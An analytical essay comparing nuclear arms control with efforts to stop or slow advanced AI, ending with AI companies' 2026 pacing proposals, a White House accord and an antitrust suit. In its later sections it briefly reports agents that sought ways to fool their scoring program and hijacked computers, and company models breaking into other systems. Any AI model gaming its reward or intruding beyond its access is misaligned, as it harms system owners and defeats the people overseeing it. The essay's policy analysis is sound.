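Fear does not always make governments more open to arms control. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War, when faulty equipment or human error made an attack seem imminent, had much effect. The Cuban missile crisis may have had more effect because Kennedy and Khrushchev lived through it for almost two weeks.

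The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the 1972 agreements, although a similar proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the later success to satellites, which could count missiles in fixed silos without permission. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in the number of long-range missiles by about 1970, so a freeze no longer locked in an American lead. Because both changes happened within a few years of each other, it is hard to say which mattered more.

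The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences because an effective defence on one side would weaken the other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and push it to build more missiles. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration, which signed the treaty, pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time.

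SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until it peaked in the mid-1980s.

Cost mattered more in the next agreements. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed two years later. This fits Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*. According to New Books Network (2026), it argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) came in July 1991, when the Soviet Union was close to collapse. That autumn the American and Soviet presidents also withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, partly because nobody knew who would control the Soviet ones.

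The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four fifths since its peak. The deepest cuts came after tensions between the superpowers had eased, so treaties probably explain only part of the decline. They made the reductions orderly and visible, but they did not lead two determined rivals to disarm.

### The end of New START

New START, the last of these treaties, was signed in 2010 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. CISAC's *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START* notes that it brought American and Russian long-range forces down to levels not seen since the 1960s. Russia suspended the treaty's inspections and data exchanges on its side in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin later offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New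 START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that this left neither country with any legally binding limit on its deployed long-range weapons.

President Trump rejected Putin's offer. He called the treaty "a badly negotiated deal" that was being "grossly violated", according to To Vima's *New START Expires but Washington and Moscow Keep Talking*, and wanted a new one that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

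The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no talks on reducing weapons, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient". The three countries had made a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022, and the five have held formal discussions since 2010 without tangible results.

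China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is about an eighth the size of the American one. Kimball suggests that the five countries first freeze the size of their forces, but China may object that a freeze would leave America ahead, as the Soviet Union objected to a plan in 1946. The earlier limits on missiles came when two rivals were roughly equal, whereas these three countries differ widely in strength.

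### When inspectors could help an attacker

Nuclear treaties are well known partly because successful arms control is unusual. Coe and Vaynman find its rarity puzzling, because two rivals could both save money by keeping the same relative strength with fewer weapons. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attacker.

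An example shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose a state that cheats has a 10% chance each year of completing a new weapon worth 60 to it, and that trying costs 1. Its expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. It loses the benefits of the deal, worth 10, if it completes the weapon or if inspectors catch it trying. If inspectors catch about 44% of unfinished attempts, the expected loss is also 5, so catching any more than that makes cheating unprofitable. If the weapon is worth 100, the expected gain rises to 9 and inspectors have to catch about 89%.

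Now suppose that inspections strict enough to catch more than 70% of attempts would reveal so much about the state's defences that its rival would do better to attack. The two states can still make a deal about the weapon worth 60, with inspectors catching between 44% and 70% of attempts, but not about the weapon worth 100. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a more valuable weapon makes agreement harder only because inspections reveal information useful to an attacker. If they didn't, the two sides could always make inspections strict enough for a deal.

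Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors might have told civilian production from military, but Britain did not want them to discover how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

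Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American spies had already infiltrated inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

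During the first negotiations over the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own factories either. The final treaty allowed narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

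Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three rivalries they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their explanation fits the Baruch Plan well, since Stalin feared both inspectors and the bombers that might follow. It does less to explain the end of New START, because the United States and Russia had already agreed on acceptable inspections and used them for years. The treaty failed because of the war in Ukraine, Trump's dislike of its terms and the wish to include China.

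### A bomb dismantled and a ban broken

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered their destruction within months. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993. International inspectors then compared the factory records with the remaining uranium and found no sign of anything missing.

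South Africa's government gave up its nuclear bombs without a matching promise from any rival, because it no longer faced a rival they would deter. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the weapons stood in the way of normal relations with other countries. Many observers also suspect that white leaders did not want a future black government to inherit the weapons. The case shows that a state can dismantle its arsenal once its reasons for keeping it disappear, but it gives little guidance on how to persuade a state that still feels threatened.

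The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons and had nearly universal support, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon began expanding its germ weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist later defected and described the programme to the British, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

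Inspections would have been difficult even if both sides had wanted them, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Suspicion also helped keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, said after emigrating to America that he had believed the United States was secretly running one too.

The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty. President Richard Nixon could do this because germs were slow and unreliable on a battlefield and America had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union's cheating was dangerous, but it did not leave America defenceless. This closely fits Jervis's most favourable case for restraint, in which a state loses little if its rival cheats. A state can therefore keep a weak agreement even with a dishonest partner if it does not badly need the weapon.

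### Valuable technologies that people slowed down

These cases all concern weapons, so they might give a misleading picture of how people treat dangerous technologies in general. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people often slow or abandon technologies that would be worth a lot of money. Grace thinks the economic forces behind new inventions are weaker than many believe. By her account, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

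Human cloning is a better example for a race between countries. Grace notes that scientists in many countries barely pursue it, even though their governments have no explicit agreement to hold back and might gain a competitive advantage from it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Widespread disapproval can apparently limit research to some extent without a treaty.

One can object that few of Grace's examples promised a decisive military advantage. A country that delays a vaccine loses lives and money, but its neighbours cannot use the vaccine to conquer it. Cloning would take decades to benefit a state. Nuclear power, another of her examples, suggests that military advantage matters. From the 1970s, fear of accidents slowed the construction of nuclear power stations in many countries, while the number of nuclear warheads worldwide kept rising.

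Genetic engineering strengthens the objection. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California early the next year and replaced the pause with safety rules. Grace rightly treats this as successful self-restraint, but the biologists were holding back from research that promised knowledge or profit. In the same years, the Soviet government saw a military use for the new methods, and scientists at Biopreparat were starting to use them to make more dangerous germs.

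Grace includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in her list, but she wonders whether they "aren't useful". Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. This is some evidence that states do not seize every military advantage, although many of these countries rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

Grace's best answer to the objection is that a superintelligence that would probably destroy whoever built it offers no advantage as a weapon, so a government that understood this would have no reason to build one. She accepts that leaders might misjudge the danger, or might want the benefits enough to take the risk. Governments have given up weapons that they thought they could do without, so their willingness to give up superintelligence depends heavily on whether their leaders come to see it the same way.

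## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

How leaders see superintelligence depends partly on what they compare it with. Analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed.

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four problem areas.

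| Problem area | Nuclear history that the works examine | One lesson they draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | The discovery of fission, the first bombs and the first attempts at control | Secrecy is unreliable |
| International security and strategy | Cold War rivalry and deterrence | Rivals need a shared idea of stability before they can agree on limits |
| International institutions and agreements | Treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants | Checking chips may be more practical than checking software |
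| Safety regulation at home | Rules for nuclear power stations | Developers should have to show that risks are below a limit set in advance |

Hatz argues that most uses of the nuclear comparison do not need a close match, in reply to the common objection that the two technologies are too different for such lessons. People can use the precise terms of deterrence and arms race theory to describe how AI differs from nuclear weapons. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI is a useful warning. Since governments once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international agency, equally ambitious proposals for AI look less absurd.

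This is persuasive, although Hatz's selection of works makes the conclusion more likely. It includes writers who set out to draw lessons from a nuclear case and leaves out those who discuss the comparison without examining a case. Predicting that AI's owners will behave like nuclear owners also relies more heavily on the comparison than the uses Hatz describes. The prediction can be wrong if the technologies differ in ways that affect their owners' willingness or ability to stop.

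### A product that people use every day

Governments keep nuclear warheads in the hope of never launching them. If Britain scrapped its warheads tomorrow, its hospitals and banks would work just as they do now. AI is harder to stop because people use AI models every day and pay for them, and would lose something at once in a shutdown. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI to stop being an extra that companies can just turn off and become part of how they build, maintain and operate every product.

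This also makes a race more likely. In the earlier example, each side did better by holding back if its rival did too, once the risk of catastrophe passed 8.3%. If holding back also means giving up products worth 2 to each side, joint restraint is worth 3 instead of 5 and the threshold rises to about 11.7%.

There is also no obvious point at which a country has enough AI. A state that can already retaliate against any attack gains little from another thousand warheads, but one of the features that *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists as unique to AI is that its advantages do not level off.

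Cheating on an agreement to stop may be less frightening with AI, however. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how others treat it. The strategic value of AI rises more gradually with its performance. A state that hid ten warheads in a disarmed world could threaten its neighbours, while one that secretly trained a slightly better model would gain only a slight advantage. This makes the agreement easier to keep, unless a single step brings a decisive lead. The article accepts that superintelligence might be such a step, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

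### Owners who answer to a government

Governments own every nuclear warhead, but companies build most of the leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person can make a decision that endangers millions, although a model would do its harm later, through the people who misused it.

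Within a single country, AI should be easier to stop than a nuclear arsenal, because a government can give orders to a company on its territory, while nobody has the authority to order the United States to disarm. In 2026 the American government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than building international frameworks.

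A government can also use its power to keep AI running. The US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel accepts that the department could reasonably have refused to buy from Anthropic, but objects to its threat to destroy the company for setting limits.

Some people conclude from the nuclear comparison that governments should take over frontier AI. Patel quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." The journalist Derek Thompson suggested to Anthropic's Jack Clark that the comparison counts against private control. Clark responded that Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests what AI models understand about nuclear technology, was a good example of cooperation.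 Patel doubts that the Pentagon would look after superintelligence better than a company would. State ownership would weaken the profit motive for continuing to develop AI, but it would not reduce the rivalry between states, which have found it very hard to give up their own weapons.

### Files and chips

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are scarce. Inspectors can also draw a fairly clear line around peaceful use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium. There is no such line for AI, and Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists create new drugs but could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

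Trained models are also just files. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread easily once their developers release the weights. Klyman and Piliero note that many models only one generation behind the best are free to download. Nobody could find and delete every copy, so a released model is much harder to get rid of than a warhead.

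Training the next frontier model is different because it takes a very large number of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The plutonium for a bomb fits in a freezer compartment, while the data centres that train frontier models are large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. A secret attempt to build superintelligence might therefore be easier to find and stop than a secret bomb. Hatz reports a similar argument by the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks that focusing inspections on chips could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed before. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises experts to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and warns them against planning for the worst case.

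AI Frontiers is less optimistic about controlling chips. Smugglers already get advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number that a model needs. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but there is no known minimum number of chips for a dangerous AI model. If training such a model took 100,000 chips today and that number halved every year, 3,125 would be enough after five years, and inspectors would be looking for a much smaller building. They also couldn't detect chips by their radiation, as they can with nuclear material. AI inspections do have an advantage over nuclear inspections, but it may not last.

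### Accidents and retaliation

A nuclear war normally begins with somebody's decision to launch, which gives that person a chance to refuse. Patel recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose instruments reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged this a false alarm and did not pass it on. People might lose control of an AI system without a clear moment to refuse. The executive who approved the fatal training run could think it was routine, so nobody would know that this was the time to stop.

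A loss of control would also harm whoever built the system. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945 without suffering nuclear retaliation, but the first country to build an uncontrollable AI would be in danger immediately. The race for the bomb is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that people will race to build such a system, because the bomb's builders expected to survive if they won. The danger to the maker should make AI easier to stop, but only if the maker believes the danger is real.

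Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it would not, and went ahead. AI researchers have no equations that could settle whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, so a developer who wants to continue can always find an expert who thinks the risk is small.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Nuclear winter is also a better match because it would harm the attacker's own people.

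A shared danger gives rivals a reason to help each other with safety. The United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. But Hatz cites a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding which found that sharing more complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side may have to reveal sensitive information. AI safety methods may well be that complex.

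Nuclear deterrence has no clear equivalent in AI, because the loser of a race to superintelligence might be unable to punish the winner. In this respect AI is harder to stop. Hatz describes one proposed substitute, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter a rival from seeking superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. This threat would have to stop the rival from building superintelligence, whereas nuclear deterrence only has to stop a rival from using weapons it already has.

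The best argument for keeping nuclear weapons does not apply to AI. Waltz defended them as a way of preventing war, but a government could not rely on an AI to deter anybody if it did not control the AI.

### Before or after the weapon exists

People who point out that thousands of warheads remain are comparing AI with weapons that already exist. AI can also be compared with the bomb between 1939 and 1945, when it was first an idea and then a project, and governments could have chosen not to build it. The better comparison depends on what one wants to stop.

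| How AI differs from nuclear weapons | Withdrawing existing models | Leaving superintelligence unbuilt |
|---|---|---|
| People use it and pay for it | Much harder | Somewhat harder, though users would keep what they have |
| Companies own it | Easier within one country | Easier within one country, unless its government wants to race |
| Anyone can copy a released model | Practically impossible once released | Little effect until somebody builds it |
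| Frontier training needs many chips | Little help, since running a model takes far fewer | Easier while the number stays large |
| An accident could strike the maker | Little effect if existing models seem safe | Easier if the maker believes it |
| The loser may be unable to retaliate | Little effect | Harder |

Disarmament is a reasonable comparison for existing models, which have owners, users and employees who would resist giving them up. The years from 1939 to 1945 are a better comparison for superintelligence, which nobody has built. They are also more useful for thinking about a loss of control, because people who lost control of a superintelligence might have no later chance to correct the mistake. The nuclear powers, by contrast, built more than 70,000 warheads and later scrapped most of them.

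The period before anyone has the technology gives some grounds for hope. Nobody has a finished superintelligence to surrender or hide, and states that started without nuclear weapons have been fairly good at restraining one another. The United States and China are not at war, as the United States and Germany were during most of the Manhattan Project. AI developers also discuss the dangers openly, so voters can object in advance, whereas the public knew nothing about the bomb until Hiroshima.

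But the bomb was built anyway. Hatz describes Grace's study of Leó Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw the danger and urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. Belfield and Ruhl wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the rush to build the bomb produced it sooner and did not deter Hitler. By July 1945, 70 of the bomb project's scientists were asking only for limits on how the United States used the weapon, in a petition Szilárd had organised.

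In at least one way, stopping AI before superintelligence is harder than stopping the atomic bomb would have been. A half-finished bomb was worthless, and the American government could have ended the project by cutting its funding. But AI companies can sell the models they build along the way and use the income to continue.

A developer might hope to get far enough ahead of its rivals to pause for safety work at the last moment. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also reviews, argues against relying on this. Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos, and Ord expects key ideas to leak from an AI developer even if its security is equally strict. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety research.

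Hatz finds that early studies tended to examine the 1940s, while more recent ones often examine later treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers finish studying it. But for anyone worried about superintelligence, the move to later examples could come too soon, because most nuclear treaties dealt with weapons that their owners already had and could control.

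### "Not a weapon at all"

Some critics reject the comparison whichever period it uses. AI Frontiers says of AI, "It's not a weapon at all." AI may help people make weapons, but so may more physics graduates, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons. AI Frontiers would rather work through bodies that already set standards for things like aviation and medicines. Patel compares AI with industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular uses rather than letting governments seize every factory. Klyman and Piliero likewise want rules for behaviour, like those in the Outer Space Treaty, which lets countries develop powerful space technology but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in space.

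The nuclear system is also a less attractive model than it once was. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without agreement, and that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

These critics are right about most AI. A model that translates letters or reads X-rays has little in common with a warhead, and a government that treated it like one would do a lot of harm. But rules about use do not deal well with a loss of control, which could happen while the developer was using the system legally. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the best comparison for now is with cars, aeroplanes or drugs, but that the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials".

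The criticism also gives little support to the view that AI will be easy to turn off. If AI is more like industry than a weapon, it will have far more users and defenders than any warhead. People kept Patel's factories running, for example, even when they knew the smoke was making them ill.

### Whether the comparison feeds a race

Other critics worry about what the comparison encourages people to do. Gibbons quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* mentions a post in which Wright's department described AI as the next Manhattan Project and promised that the United States would win. Rivals could take such statements as evidence that the United States will not hold back, and in a stag hunt that may be enough to make them race too.

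It is hard to tell how much the slogans matter. Officials who want America to lead would probably want that even if nobody mentioned the 1940s, and companies compete for customers regardless of what ministers say. People have also used the nuclear comparison to argue for caution. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and several AI leaders have proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

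The Manhattan Project is a poor argument for racing, since the German bomb its scientists feared did not exist. A minister who cites it should also explain how America would find out if its fears about its rivals' AI today were similarly mistaken.

### From "can" to "will"

Nuclear arsenals show that people who can stop something dangerous do not always do so, whether rivalry traps the owners or they simply want the weapons. This one example is enough to disprove the assumption usually made by people who ask why nobody can just switch AI off, which is that anyone able to stop a danger will. The example still applies even though AI is a commercial product made of software, because it concerns the people who control a danger rather than the technology.

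South Africa dismantled its bombs once it no longer had a use for them, but one exception cannot show what AI's owners will do. AI could harm its own developers, which should make them more willing to stop than nuclear powers have been, but the money they earn from it should make them less willing. We cannot tell from the comparison which will matter more. Anyone who relies on the off switch has to show that it works and also give a reason to expect that the people in charge of it will want to use it in time, even if their rivals have not used theirs.

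## Agreements among companies to slow down

A company that expects its rivals to keep going can slow down by itself and hope they follow, promise to slow down if the others do, or ask the government to make everyone slow down. In the autumn of 2026, the leading American companies tried some version of all three. Most of them spoke of pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

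### What each approach needs

The table applies the three approaches to the earlier example of two rivals, A and B, who each get 5 if both hold back. The risk of catastrophe is 10% in the stag hunt and 5% in the prisoner's dilemma.

| A's approach | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down first, in public | B follows, and each gets 5 | B races, and A gets −2.5 instead of −0.6 |
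| Promise to slow down if B does | Works if each trusts the other | Works if cheating is likely enough to come to light |
| Ask for a law that penalises racing | Works if each expects the other to obey | Works if the expected penalty is more than 2 |

In a stag hunt, each company prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. One company can make joint restraint more likely by holding back first. Two companies that choose at the same moment may both race out of distrust, but if one has already held back, the other no longer has to guess, provided it can see what the first is doing. With several rivals, a single one that prefers to race can prevent joint restraint.

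A promise to slow down can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. If B secretly races while A keeps its word, B gets 7 instead of 5. But if A finds out in time and races too, B gets −0.6. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance that A finds out in time is above about 26%. The companies therefore need a way to check on one another and an agreed definition of slowing down.

A law removes the need for trust, but somebody still has to catch offenders. If the authorities catch only a quarter of them, the penalty in the example must exceed 8 rather than 2. The government must also want such a law.

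### A letter and an essay

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and two of Anthropic's leaders, Jared Kaplan and chief executive Dario Amodei. The letter describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

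The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A public list of names is useful because rivals in a stag hunt can race simply because they do not know that they agree about the danger. But most of the signatories do not run their companies, and a rival cannot safely infer from a researcher's signature what their board would do.

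Amodei went further on 12 September. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

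Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can teach them a great deal, so an extra year or two would now be worth having. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
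2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step, giving evaluators access, was the only one Anthropic committed to take regardless of what other companies did. Access does not slow AI development, but it makes a later promise to slow down easier to check, and a deal in a prisoner's dilemma needs promises that can be checked. It was therefore a sensible place to start, though also the easiest step.

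Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the essay on the day it appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Their replies suggest that no leader of a major developer wanted to defend racing in public. But they are weak evidence of what the companies would do, because a company that meant to race could have said the same without giving anything up.

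### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The company leaders were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up.

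| Layer | Who does the work | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who train and run the models | Monitor capabilities and alignment, and stop models from breaking into other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently |
| 4 | Independent members of the board | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that faults are fixed |

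The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings about safety months before the company's models started breaking into other systems, according to a New York Times report cited by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Outside auditors and an independent board committee might have helped there, but none of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Nvidia, one of the signatories, sells AI chips, which would be less urgent to buy in a slowdown.

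That week, the companies also voiced concerns about safety while seeking money from investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would put off its share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence, but OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

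### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

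The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than a tenth of the 42 days that Anthropic gave up.

A company acting alone cannot postpone the danger by more than its lead over the next developer. Suppose one company would build a dangerous model in 300 days and its closest rival in 303. If the first company waits six weeks, the rival builds the model first, and the danger is delayed by only three days. If both companies wait, it is delayed by the full six weeks. Anthropic may also make up some of the time later, because its smaller-scale research continues during the wait.

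Despite this estimate, the delay may make Anthropic's next model safer, whenever the others finish theirs. It also gives rivals better evidence of Anthropic's motives than an essay could, since a company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to give up six weeks. In a stag hunt, that evidence could matter far more than the three days, if someone responds to it.

### Choosing what to limit

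On the same day, Altman and Brockman made their own proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

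This is a conditional promise, so it needs a measure that every company accepts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better model that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Any developer can calculate perplexity, and companies can compare their results if they use the same text.

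Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text.

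A limit on perplexity could lead companies to compete on whatever perplexity does not measure, much as SALT I's limit on launchers encouraged missiles with several warheads. Competition in reinforcement learning would be bad, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents looking for ways to fool their scoring program. Still, the exchange was more useful than the declarations of September, because the two rivals were arguing about a number and one of them had published its own.

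### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, because these agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse products for customers. An agreement with a good purpose can still be illegal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price, and rejected the engineers' argument that such bidding would endanger public safety.

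Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on behalf of paying customers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the public statements of 12 September amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

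The subscribers accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to the companies agreeing among themselves. If they are right, the law obstructs a company's promise to slow down if the others do, which would protect a careful company from being the only one to slow down. The subscribers' lead lawyer also sees a danger in AI, saying that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between self-interested companies control its safety.

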